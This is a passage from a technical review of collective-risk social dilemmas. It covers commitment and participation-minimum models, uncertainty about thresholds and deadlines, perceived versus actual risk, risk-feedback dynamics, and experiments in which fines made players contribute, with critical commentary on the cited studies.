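$$\varepsilon \le \frac{c(m-1)}{H_N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa \ge \frac{(N-m)c + H_N\,\varepsilon}{N\,H_{N-1}}, \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

The sums H appear because each of k proposers pays ε/k, and the comparison gives equal weight to every possible k.

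For groups of five with m = 3 and c = 1, the arrangement cost can be at most 0.88. If it is 0.25, the compensation must be at least 0.25 too, but it must exceed 0.45 to deter the first fake committer in a population of proposers. That player saves 1.05 in contribution and arrangement cost but loses only 0.60 from the smaller common pool.

In the main example, the compensation is 2, and a population of 100 consists of proposers about 64% of the time. Doubling the cost of arranging commitments from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers this to 49%. Once the compensation is high enough, raising it further makes little difference, so the arrangement cost matters more.

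Han and colleagues cite two experiments in support. In one, people contributed a lot under binding agreements and little when they could break them freely. In the other, people contributed a lot when those who committed had to leave a large enough deposit. But arranging an agreement cost nothing in either experiment, so neither tested the cost that matters most in the model.

### Avoiding outsiders or restricting their benefit

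If some people refuse to commit, proposers can either call off the project or go ahead and pay an extra cost to restrict them to a fraction ψ of what each member receives.

In the example with groups of five and an arrangement cost of 0.25, full exclusion is better than calling off the project if exclusion costs less than about 3.3. If outsiders still get a quarter of a member's share (ψ = 0.25), the limit falls to about 1. If they get more than about 43%, calling off the project is better even when restriction is free. At a restriction cost of 0.5, proposers who restricted outsiders prevailed 70% of the time when ψ was 0.25 and 36% when it was 0.5. Restriction becomes more attractive in larger groups, where a single refusal is more likely to stop the project and more proposers can share the cost.

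These results do not apply well to a collective-risk dilemma. In the model, whatever outsiders lose goes to the members, but a country cannot get a safer climate by denying one to its neighbours. Calling off the project also gives everyone a payoff of zero in the model, whereas in a collective-risk dilemma it leaves people exposed to the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that a club of willing countries would have to withhold something else, such as trade arrangements or a new technology.

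### Participation minimums

Most treaties don't require everyone to join. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 ratifications to take effect, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, let proposers go ahead once J of the N group members, including themselves, have committed. Proposers are favoured over defectors who refuse to commit if

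$$\varepsilon \le \frac{m + J - N - 1}{H_N - H_{J-1}}\; c.$$

In groups of five with m = 3, a minimum of three works only if arranging the agreement is free. With a minimum of four, the limit on the arrangement cost is 2.2, so the earlier, lower limit of 0.88 applies. Simulations with an arrangement cost of 0.25 also favoured a minimum of four. The best minimum was higher when contributions produced less or agreements cost more to arrange.

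The game with chips illustrates how requiring a minimum number of members can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. Each player gets €14.50 if nobody contributes and €24 if everyone contributes everything. Suppose an agreement binds its members to contribute all their chips, but only if all five players join, and that nobody contributes otherwise. When four have joined, the fifth gets €24 by joining and €14.50 by refusing, because the others contribute nothing if the fifth refuses. Pledges could help here because players only need to be confident that the others will join.

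A minimum of four members is less effective. If three players have joined, a fourth raises their expected payoff from €14.50 to €15 by joining. But once four have joined, a fifth can expect €30.50 by staying out and keeping every chip. The agreement will therefore probably have four members, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In a collective-risk dilemma, a natural minimum is the threshold M itself. Suppose that members of an agreement contribute only if at least M of the group have joined, and that joining is binding and free. With b = 1, the average advantage of joining is

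$$r\,\Gamma(x) - c\,Q(x),$$

where x is now the share of people who join and Q(x) is the probability that at least M − 1 partners do. The cost term is smaller than the basic model's c because people who join too small an agreement pay nothing. When few people join, Q is almost equal to Γ, so joining pays whenever r is greater than c.

For groups of six with M = 3 and c = 0.1, the coordination barrier disappears, and the minimum risk needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.29 to 0.10. At a risk of r = 0.2, where a large population would otherwise end up with no contributors, about 42% of people join and 49% of groups reach the threshold. Growth is slow at first because few groups have enough willing members. A sanctioning institution with a quorum is harder to start because its first supporters pay the tax before it exists.

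The barrier returns if someone must pay to arrange the agreement before knowing whether enough others will join. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* includes this upfront cost in a two-player model.

Members must also be willing to stop if too few join. This is easy to believe when the minimum is M, because contributions below the threshold achieve nothing. In the game of Han and colleagues with five players, m = 3 and a minimum of five, it is harder to believe. If one player refuses, the other four would still earn 1.4 each by going ahead, before arrangement costs, and nothing by stopping. A player who expects them to go ahead can safely refuse.

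A minimum number of members does not determine how much each should give. In the model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), each party sets its own contribution, and the parties must then accept the whole set of pledges. The resulting pledges are inefficient.

A participation minimum doesn't help imitators when one disaster threatens everyone (N = Z), because outsiders still earn more than members whenever the agreement is in force. It could still help governments that think ahead.

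## Uncertainty about the threshold and the deadline

Pledges and participation minimums work best when members know the total contribution needed. In climate negotiations, governments don't know exactly how much warming would trigger a disaster or when it would strike. Each contribution is less likely to decide the outcome when the threshold is uncertain. Uncertainty about the deadline doesn't change the amount required, but it makes waiting dangerous.

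### An uncertain threshold in the basic model

Suppose the threshold is M with probability q_M, and players contribute before finding out which value applies. The pivotal probability is then an average over the possible thresholds:

$$\bar\Gamma(x) = \sum_M q_M\,\Gamma_M(x),$$

where Γ_M(x) is the pivotal probability for a known threshold M. Cooperation in a large population grows when r times this average exceeds c. Here r is the actual risk.

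In groups of six with c = 0.1 and a known threshold of three, the pivotal probability peaks at 0.346. If the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, the peak falls to about 0.28, because the curves for the three thresholds peak at different levels of cooperation. The minimum risk at which cooperation can last therefore rises from 0.29 to about 0.36.

| Risk r | Threshold | Coordination barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed |
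|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.30 | 2, 3 or 4 | none | none | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 94% |

Uncertainty therefore does the most harm when the risk is barely high enough for cooperation, and it can help at higher risks. When few people cooperate, a group is more likely to be one contributor short of a threshold of two than of a threshold of three. When most people cooperate, it is more likely to be one short of a threshold of four. In this example, uncertainty lowers the barrier once r exceeds about 0.42 and raises the coexistence point once r exceeds about 0.50. More people then contribute, but slightly fewer groups succeed because some groups turn out to need four contributors.

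A wider spread of possible thresholds can remove the barrier. If the threshold might be one, even a lone cooperator is sometimes decisive. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, each contribution is decisive with probability 1/6 whatever the others do, so every contribution reduces the risk by the same amount, as in the game described earlier.

Pacheco and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold with a probability distribution. They concluded that uncertainty undermines coordination, with consequences ranging from mild to disastrous, and recommended making collective goals as certain as possible. The example supports this advice at low risk, but not for a population at high risk that is struggling to get past the barrier.

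Groups that can agree on who contributes lose more from uncertainty than imitators do. When the threshold is known to be three, an arrangement with exactly three contributors is stable if the risk r exceeds 0.1. If the threshold might be two, three or four, a group needs four contributors to be safe, and each is decisive only if the threshold turns out to be four. They keep contributing only if r/3 exceeds 0.1, so the minimum risk needed to sustain contributions triples to 0.3. For imitators, this minimum rises by about a quarter, because they meet random partners and their contributions were seldom decisive even when the threshold was known. For the same reason, uncertainty of one contributor either way hardly matters in a group of 48 that needs about 24, where the minimum rises only from 0.86 to 0.89.

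### How much uncertainty a group can bear

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before cooperation fails. Each member of a ten-person group had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group missed the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number drawn uniformly from a range centred on 150. Players proposed a group target, made non-binding pledges and then contributed once.

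With a known threshold, a group that contributes exactly 150 chips is in equilibrium, because anyone who holds back a chip loses €15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. If the threshold is uncertain, one more chip within the range reduces the probability of disaster by only one divided by the width of the range. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so contributing it is worthwhile only if

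$$\frac{15}{\text{width}} \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{that is, if the width is at most } 15.8 \text{ chips.}$$

Beyond this width, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, although the group as a whole would still gain from eliminating the risk. Ten groups played under each condition:

| Threshold | Value of one more chip in avoided loss | Average group contribution | Groups' chances of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
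|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if decisive | 151 | 8 of 10 avoided it | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 154 | certain for 4, 30–80% for 6 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 113 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77 | 7% for one group, none for 9 | 18% |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 to 20 chips cut the average contribution by almost a quarter, and every group fell short of even the lowest possible threshold. Contributions dropped where the theory predicted, but not to zero, partly because giving a chip cost a player only €0.05 after the return.

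The average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips with a known threshold to 15.8 with the widest range of possible thresholds, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In questionnaires, players facing the wider ranges said they had mainly used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. Pledges were therefore reliable where keeping them was an equilibrium, as in the experiments with pledges described earlier.

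The first and last rows of the table come from an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). It also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss, which made no difference to collective action. This fits the calculation, in which only the average loss matters, just as only the average risk r matters in the basic model. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, a player who cares only about average earnings still expects to lose €15, and one chip can still decide whether the group reaches the threshold. Uncertainty about the loss therefore doesn't reduce the expected effect of a contribution, as uncertainty about the threshold does.

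The limit of 15.8 chips is specific to this game because it grows in proportion to the loss. If the disaster cost each member €30, the limit would be about 32 chips, and cooperation would be an equilibrium with a range of 135–165. Better science is therefore only one way to make cooperation an equilibrium. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which let countries protecting the ozone layer penalise those that stayed out.

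### When better information arrives halfway

Scientists might locate a climate threshold more precisely as the world approaches it, but players in the 2014 experiment knew the range from the start and decided only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore gave groups of six an unexpected warning after five of ten rounds. Each player had $40 and could give up to $4 per round. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

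| Threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Groups given the more precise warning contributed significantly more in the second half than groups given no warning. Their chance of avoiding the loss was also higher, but with ten groups per condition this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The less precise warning had no clear effect on either measure.

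Groups without a warning had a 42% chance of success, compared with near-certain failure in the 2012 experiment, even though the range was wider. Much of the difference comes from where the ranges begin. In the chip game with a range of 100–200, the first 100 chips don't reduce the risk at all. With a range of $0–240, every dollar reduces the risk, so a group that gives $101 has a 42% chance of success (101/240).

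Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold value. But they use "10%" for both $108–132, which is 10% either side of the average, and 145–155 chips, which is about 3% either side. Groups in the chip game failed completely at about 7% either side. No single percentage fits both experiments, and the reason may be that the incentives differed. In the chip game, players risked a fixed sum that they could not contribute. In the ten-round game, they risked the same money they could contribute, so contributing a dollar cost them less because they might have lost it anyway.

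The same reasoning explains why groups with the precise warning gave too little to be sure of safety. When a group has given $120 and the threshold is somewhere in $108–132, another dollar reduces a typical player's expected loss by about $0.75. Giving that dollar costs the player only about $0.55 on average, because they would probably have lost part of it anyway. As the group gives more, players become more likely to keep the money they hold back, so giving a dollar costs them more. The cost equals the benefit when the group has given about $125. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate an equilibrium of $124.71, and their groups gave $124.20 on average. Only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that guaranteed safety, although it would have cost each person just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

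### When it pays to wait

When the deadline is fixed and the threshold is sharp, only the final total matters, so players in the simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen put off paying until the second half of the game. The limit on each payment kept them from waiting longer, since a player who owes €20 and can pay at most €4 per round must start by the sixth of ten rounds.

*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) describes a model in which the timing of possible losses varies. In most of the simulations, two players contribute over up to four rounds, and their total contributions so far determine the probability of a loss. A loss can occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one round chosen at random. Each loss takes a fraction α of what a player still has.

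If a loss is possible in both rounds of a two-round game, a player with initial wealth W who pays c₁ and then c₂ can expect

$$\pi = \bigl(1-\alpha\,p(C_2)\bigr)\Bigl[\bigl(1-\alpha\,p(C_1)\bigr)(W-c_1)-c_2\Bigr],$$

where p(C) is the probability of a loss when the two players have contributed C in total. Early money appears in both C₁ and C₂ and so protects a player twice. Suppose each player starts with 1 and gives 0.3, a loss takes half of what they have, and its probability falls in a straight line from one to zero as they give everything. If both pay in the first round, each can expect to keep 0.30. If both wait until the second, each can expect only 0.13. When a loss is possible only at the end, they keep 0.46 either way, and a player who waits can also see what the other does.

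In the simulations, waiting succeeded only when players knew the date of the loss and could eliminate the risk by contributing. When losses could recur, players contributed heavily in the first round, even if each loss took only part of their wealth. When a single loss came at a random time, players contributed about as much in total as when it came in the last round, but they contributed earlier.

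### Playing without a known last round

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) tested an uncertain deadline with 246 participants in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*. They repeated the 90% condition of the 2008 experiment, with its target of 120 units (20 per player), but did not mention the climate. Some groups knew that there would be ten rounds. For others, a virtual die decided whether the game would end after each round, starting from the eighth round in one condition and the sixth in another. The average length was ten rounds in every condition, and participants knew this.

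| | Ends after round 10 | Can end from round 8 | Can end from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending after each such round | – | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| Members of successful groups who gave less than 20 | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Exactly 20 | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| More than 20 | 38% | 44% | 50% |

Groups with a known deadline gave about 12 units per round, just enough to reach the threshold on time. Their contributions were much steadier than those in the simulations, where players delayed giving. One reason may be that people contribute early to influence one another. Hilbe and colleagues found that groups did better when they could spread contributions over several rounds, especially at intermediate risk.

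Groups with an uncertain deadline paid more at the start. At 12 units per round, they would have had time to reach the target in only 44% of games that could end from round eight and 41% of games that could end from round six. When games could end from round eight, groups paid on average close to the 15 units per round needed to finish by then. When games could end from round six, they paid even faster, but still less than the 20 units per round needed.

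The penalty for delay helps explain this. Suppose each member of a group holds 20 units, and the group could reach the target now but waits one more round. If the game has a one-in-three chance of ending first, the delay costs each member 6 units on average. With a one-in-five chance, it costs 3.6. When the game can end from round six, the danger starts earlier but is smaller in each round, and avoiding it completely requires much faster payments.

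This is also why the two kinds of uncertainty affect contributions so differently. Players who don't know the deadline still know that 120 units will make them safe, so the payment that completes the target remains decisive. When the threshold is uncertain, players cannot tell which payment will complete the target.

Early payments did not make groups more successful than those with a known deadline. The differences in success were not statistically significant (p = 0.50), and chance contributed to the low number in the last column because eight of those 15 games ended before round eight, compared with an expected five or so. The result doesn't contradict the simulations in which early action helped. In those simulations, losses could recur or each contribution reduced the risk, whereas in the experiment an incomplete fund gave no protection, however early people had paid into it.

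### Reciprocation and unequal contributions

Under an uncertain deadline, members of successful groups gave more after the others had given more in the previous round. Members of failed groups did so less or not at all. With a known deadline, there was no significant relationship between a player's contribution and the others' previous contributions, though successful players tended slightly to compensate for one another's low contributions. A shortfall is easier to repair when everyone knows how many rounds remain. When the next round may be the last, low contributions are a reason to doubt that the group will reach the threshold, and giving extra could waste more money.

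Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that reciprocity appears important for success, but the evidence is only correlational. Some groups may have had more generous members, who would both give and receive more without responding to one another. Participants could also see each person's payment in the previous round but not the total in the common account, which made them likely to respond to those payments.

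Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the unequal contributions may reflect different attitudes to risk, with cautious players contributing early and others betting that the game will last longer. But hurrying can make contributions unequal even when players have the same attitude to risk. A group in a hurry relies on whoever will contribute first, and once it reaches the target, slower members have no reason to catch up. With a known deadline, slower members have more time to contribute their share.

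An evolutionary model in the same study contains players who always give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, reciprocators and compensators. All of them stop giving once the group reaches the target. Reciprocators give 2 units in the first round and then 4 whenever the other five gave at least 10 in total. A group of six reciprocators therefore collects 12 units in the first round and 24 in each later round, and passes the target in round six, the first round in which the more uncertain game can end. A group whose members each give 2 units per round reaches the target in round ten. In the model, this steady strategy is stable only with a known deadline, and reciprocators become more common among contributors as uncertainty grows.

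The model is less convincing on success and inequality. In their preprint, Fernández Domingos and colleagues assign steady groups a 100% chance of success even when the game may end before round ten. They also measure inequality by comparing populations in which everyone follows the same strategy. In such a population, all members of a group give the same total, so the calculation cannot explain why some members give more than others within a group.

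Compensating can be the better response when each round is a separate dilemma. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) models players who defect at first and start contributing if too few others do and the risk exceeds their tolerance. The game lasts five rounds on average, and each round has its own threshold and its own possible loss, so a player who starts contributing after a failed round can still protect the group in later ones. With groups of six, a threshold of three and a risk of 0.3, cooperation stayed high when players switched early enough. If they waited until the fifth round, the population could end up with no unconditional cooperators, depending on its initial state.

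## Perceived risk and risk that changes with behaviour

Most of the models so far keep the risk fixed, whatever players believe and however they behaved before, even when players don't know the threshold or the deadline. In practice, people misjudge dangers, and their behaviour can make a danger larger or smaller. Perceived risk affects whether people contribute, while actual risk determines how often groups that miss the threshold suffer a disaster.

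### Which risk the models contain

Santos and Pacheco call r the perception of risk, as do Vasconcelos and colleagues in their punisher model, but in both models r is the actual probability of loss. Players respond only to payoffs, so a campaign that changed only beliefs would have no effect in either model.

Beliefs can matter if players instead compare the payoffs they expect, using a perceived risk q. Cooperation then grows when qΓ(x) exceeds c, while losses still depend on r. For groups of six with a threshold of three and c = 0.1, a large population that starts above any barrier ends up as follows:

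| Actual risk r | Perceived risk q | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 72% | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.93 |

Raising perceived risk helps most when people underestimate a serious danger. Raising it can also help when people end up overestimating the danger, because accurate beliefs don't sustain cooperation when the actual risk is 0.25. But if the actual risk is below about 0.07, people who believe it is 0.5 spend more on prevention than they save.

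The distinction between perceived and actual risk also affects policy advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend local institutions partly because the perception of climate risk is low. This reasoning holds only if governments act on the losses they expect. If governments instead copied whoever did better in practice, and the actual risk were 0.5, the model would predict high group achievement with either kind of institution.

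Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about a risk differ from what they have been told. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, told students that a group that missed its target would have a 50% chance of losing its remaining money. When students were asked whether the money would be lost, 60.6% of answers were yes. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pessimism may encourage action. However, the result doesn't show that pessimism raised contributions, because someone who believes the risk is exactly 50% could answer either way, and only groups that could communicate were asked the question.

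### Risk that depends on the shortfall

In the basic model, a group one contributor short faces the same risk as a group in which nobody contributes. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, made the risk grow with the shortfall. Their players live on a grid, and each plays in five overlapping groups of five. A group with S contributors and a target of T faces the risk

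$$r = \tanh\,[h(T-S)] \quad \text{if } S < T,$$

and no risk otherwise. They call h the strength of feedback. With a target of 4.5, which only a group of five contributors can reach, the formula gives:

| Contributors | h = 0.1 | h = 0.8 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a contribution cost of 0.2, cooperators took over at h = 0.8, but defectors took over at h = 0.1 and h = 10. At h = 0.1, no contribution lowers the risk by more than about 0.1, so none is worth its cost. At h = 10, only the fifth contribution matters, and cooperators next to defectors do no better than if their whole group had defected. At h = 0.8, the fourth contribution lowers the risk by 0.45 and the fifth by 0.38, so cooperators can spread from the edge of a cluster even when their groups miss the target.

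For moderate targets, Chen and colleagues found that a larger h was generally better. "Stronger feedback" is a confusing name for a larger h, since a very large h makes loss almost certain after any shortfall, as in the basic model with r = 1. Raising h also raises the overall risk, which accounts for part of its benefit. The result for demanding targets is more informative, because a lower risk for near misses made cooperation possible there.

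### Two stable outcomes, or a cycle

The risk in the grid model depends only on what a group does now. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, let the actual risk build up or decline over time. In their simpler version, with b = 1,

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[\,r\,\Gamma(x) - c\,], \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r)\,[\,u(1-x) - x\,].$$

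A small ε means that people change their behaviour faster than the risk changes. The parameter u measures how strongly defection raises the risk compared with how strongly cooperation lowers it. Risk rises while the share of cooperators is below u/(1 + u) and falls while it is above. A mixture can therefore last at an intermediate risk only if

$$x^* = \frac{u}{1+u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^* = \frac{c}{\Gamma(x^*)}.$$

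Liu and colleagues' examples use groups of six with a threshold of three, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.1:

| u | Share x* | Risk r* | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.30 | Collapse |
| 2/3 | 40% | 0.29 | A cycle or collapse |
| 2 | 67% | 0.61 | A stable mixture or collapse |
| 4 | 80% | none | 74% cooperators at a risk of 1, or collapse |

In a collapse, everyone defects and the risk rises to one. This outcome is always stable because a lone cooperator is never pivotal.

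At u = 2, a population that starts with 40% cooperators and a risk of 0.3 reaches the stable mixture, where 90% of groups succeed. Cooperation collapses in a population that starts with 10% cooperators and a risk of 0.1. The risk soon rises, but by then too few cooperators remain for a contribution to be decisive.

At u = 2/3, Γ peaks exactly at x*. Solving the equations for a population that starts with 40% cooperators and a risk of 0.5 shows that cooperation first grows to about 58%, which lowers the risk. Contributing then stops being worthwhile, and cooperation is back at 40% when the risk reaches 0.23. It keeps falling to 24% while the risk climbs again, then recovers to 40% as the risk returns to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. If the risk starts at 0.2 instead, cooperation disappears before the risk has grown enough to revive it.

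At u = 2/3, Liu and colleagues' equations give each starting point its own cycle, although they describe a single stable cycle that populations approach from different starting points. The swings die out if u is any larger and grow until cooperation collapses if it is any smaller. Lasting cycles in this version therefore require u to be exactly 2/3, although swings could persist for a long time near that value. The two stable outcomes are a much more robust result.

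The formula for x*, the stable share of cooperators, doesn't contain the contribution cost c, so an incentive that covers half of that cost leaves the share at 67%. The incentive does lower the risk at which players are willing to contribute, from 0.61 to 0.30. Cooperation rises at first, which reduces the risk, and the lower risk then brings cooperation back to its original level. The incentive is still useful because groups that miss the threshold suffer a disaster half as often.

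### When the cost changes too

Contributing may cost less as more people do it, for example because countries share clean technology. Wang, Hua and colleagues added this to the model in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026). The cost falls as cooperation spreads and rises with the actual risk. In their examples, groups of eight need five contributors, and contributing costs between 5% and 15% of the endowment.

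Full defection with the highest risk and cost is again always stable. But there can be two other stable outcomes, as in this example:

| Cooperators | Risk | Cost, share of endowment | Groups that succeed | Average payoff, share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| 77% | 1.00 | 15% | 91% | 0.80 |
| 82% | 0.57 | 5% | 96% | 0.94 |

A population can therefore avoid collapse and still be stuck paying three times as much as necessary, under a much greater risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could move a population to a better outcome, but it has to be large enough. With the risk held at one, lowering the cost from 15% to 5% lowers the barrier from 36% to 24% cooperators, so a population of defectors would still need a subsidy that covers the entire cost.

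### Risk that falls with overall success

Pacheco and Santos link risk to the success of groups instead of the number of cooperators, in the population of rich and poor players described earlier. If η is the current fraction of groups that reach their target, the risk is

$$r = (1-\eta)^\sigma.$$

Their main example uses σ = 0.5, so the risk stays high until most groups succeed. Without homophily, the population spends most of its time near a point where about 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contribute. Average group achievement is 84%.

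They describe this as stable cooperation at low risk, with perceived risk below 10%. But their formula gives a risk of about 0.4 when 84% of groups succeed, which makes the result less surprising. Feedback keeps the risk close to one when few groups succeed, which helps cooperation start, and still leaves a substantial risk when most succeed.

When Pacheco and Santos made the risk faced by the rich fall faster with success, group achievement dropped, but the same change for the poor had little effect. This fits the tendency of the poor in this model to copy the rich.

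Pacheco and Santos also consider a point of no return, a level of success below which r drops to zero because contributing no longer seems worthwhile. Without homophily, group achievement hardly changed until they set this level above 60%. With complete homophily, cooperation had already collapsed at 25%. Setting r to zero is a reasonable way to represent people who have lost hope, but it doesn't represent the damage they suffer. In the payoffs, zero risk means that failed groups lose nothing.

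As in the earlier models, the text describes r as perceived risk, but r determines actual losses in the payoffs. Pacheco and Santos acknowledge that there are no data on how perceived risk changes between low and high levels of cooperation, so the choice of σ is a guess.

### Paying to learn the risk

People can also correct their beliefs by investigating. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, where the actual risk varies at random between zero and one, adaptive players pay to learn it and contribute only if it is at least as high as their personal tolerance. The others always contribute or never do. (*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) studies players who pay to learn the threshold instead.)

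In the main examples, 60 people play in groups of six with a threshold of three and a contribution cost of 0.1. Adaptive players did best when information was cheap and their tolerance was about 0.5. The probability that a contribution is decisive helps explain this. In a large population without adaptive players, the average risk of 0.5 leads to 63% cooperators, and this probability is 0.2. A newcomer who knows the risk r therefore gains by contributing only when 0.2r exceeds the cost of 0.1, which means r is above 0.5. Following this rule earns 0.025 more on average than always or never contributing, so the information is worth buying only if it costs less than that.

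A tolerance of 0.5 is too high for the group, however. If everyone is adaptive and has the same tolerance, either all six members contribute or none do:

| Tolerance | Games in which the group succeeds | Average payoff before the cost of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.66 |

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in mixed populations. With a tolerance of 0.2 and cheap information, adaptive players raised both cooperation and group achievement compared with a population without them. With tolerances of 0.6 and 0.8, adaptive players lowered both, and making information more expensive increased cooperation because fewer players remained adaptive.

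Information about the risk therefore helps if people respond to moderate risks, but does harm if they use it to justify inaction until the danger is extreme. Tolerances can't evolve in this model, so it doesn't show whether a population would settle on helpful ones. Selection is also very weak, since players copy someone who earns 0.1 more with a probability of only 0.51. The model also assumes that adaptive players always learn the exact risk.

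### What to do when success lowers perceived risk

When most groups reach the threshold, the risk of disaster can look smaller than it is. Suppose the actual risk is 0.9 and a population of groups of six is at its coexistence point, where 95% of groups reach the threshold. Only about 5% of all groups then suffer a disaster. Someone who took that frequency as the risk would greatly underestimate the chance of disaster for a group that falls short. If everyone made this mistake, cooperation would decline, because it needs a perceived risk of at least 0.29.

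An institution should therefore publicise how often groups suffer a disaster after missing the threshold, instead of how often disasters happen overall. It can do this by reporting on failures and near misses elsewhere. When one disaster threatens everybody, there may be no failed group to report on, and the institution then has to rely on scientific estimates that people may find less convincing.

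The institution should also keep an incentive strong enough to sustain cooperation when people stop worrying about the risk. If perceived risk falls to 0.2 in the example, cooperation can last only with an incentive gap above 0.03, and keeping 63% of people contributing takes a gap of 0.06. If perceived risk falls to zero, the gap must cover the full cost of 0.1.

A partial incentive may not be enough if perceived risk keeps falling while cooperation is high. In Liu and colleagues' equations, the lower risk eventually cancels the incentive's effect on cooperation. If r is the actual risk, people still become safer, but if only perceived risk falls, they become less worried without becoming any safer. A standing fine slightly larger than the cost of contributing avoids this problem. Apart from monitoring, it costs little when few people defect.

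This limits the earlier case for temporary incentives, because an institution can safely withdraw them only if perceived risk will stay high enough without them. Members who become less concerned may stop funding enforcement as well as stop contributing, so the institution should secure its budget before that happens.

When the actual risk falls, for instance because a new technology makes failure less harmful, incentives should fall too. If the risk is below 0.05, prevention costs a group of six more than it saves, and an institution that kept exaggerating the danger would make people pay for protection they no longer need.

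## What experiments with people and language models show

Most of the advice about incentives so far comes from calculations that assume players copy whoever earns more. Experimenters have tested parts of it on people, mostly students playing variants of the 2008 game. In 2026, researchers also used language models as players. Researchers have studied fines far more than rewards.

### How large a fine has to be

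In *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added fines to the game in an experiment with 720 students in China. Groups of two, five or ten played for ten rounds. Each student started with 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 per round. The group needed an average of 1 per person per round. If it fell short, everyone lost their savings with a probability of 50% in most sessions, and 20% or 80% in others. After each round, a random draw decided whether the experimenters fined everyone who had given nothing. The fine was 3 units, and the whole group shared an enforcement cost of 1 unit per fine.

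In a group of five, giving nothing in a round saves 1 unit but costs 3.2p units on average, where p is the probability of punishment. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore stop free-riding once p exceeds about 31%, whatever the others do. With punishment probabilities up to 60%, the students still gave nothing in about 30% of their decisions, although at 60% free-riding cost almost twice what it saved. Contributing became nearly universal only at probabilities of 80% or higher.

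Jiang and colleagues think students underestimated the chance of a fine. But they asked a student about this chance only when the student had just given nothing. Students who expected a fine had probably contributed, so their answers are missing, and the true error may be smaller.

Certain punishment worked well at every group size. To reach the target, students had to give an average of 10 units each over the game:

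| Group size | Average contribution without fines | With certain fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 10.3 |

About one in ten groups of five reached the target without fines, while every group of ten reached it when fines were certain. The results in the middle column fit the prediction that larger groups do worse when the required share stays fixed. Only 16 groups of ten took part across all conditions, so their figures are rough.

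The fine may have worked partly because it made clear how much to give. The smallest contribution that avoided it was 1 unit, which was also the fair share. When the fine was certain, 87% of players in groups of ten gave that amount, and contributions of 0 and 2 units both became rarer.

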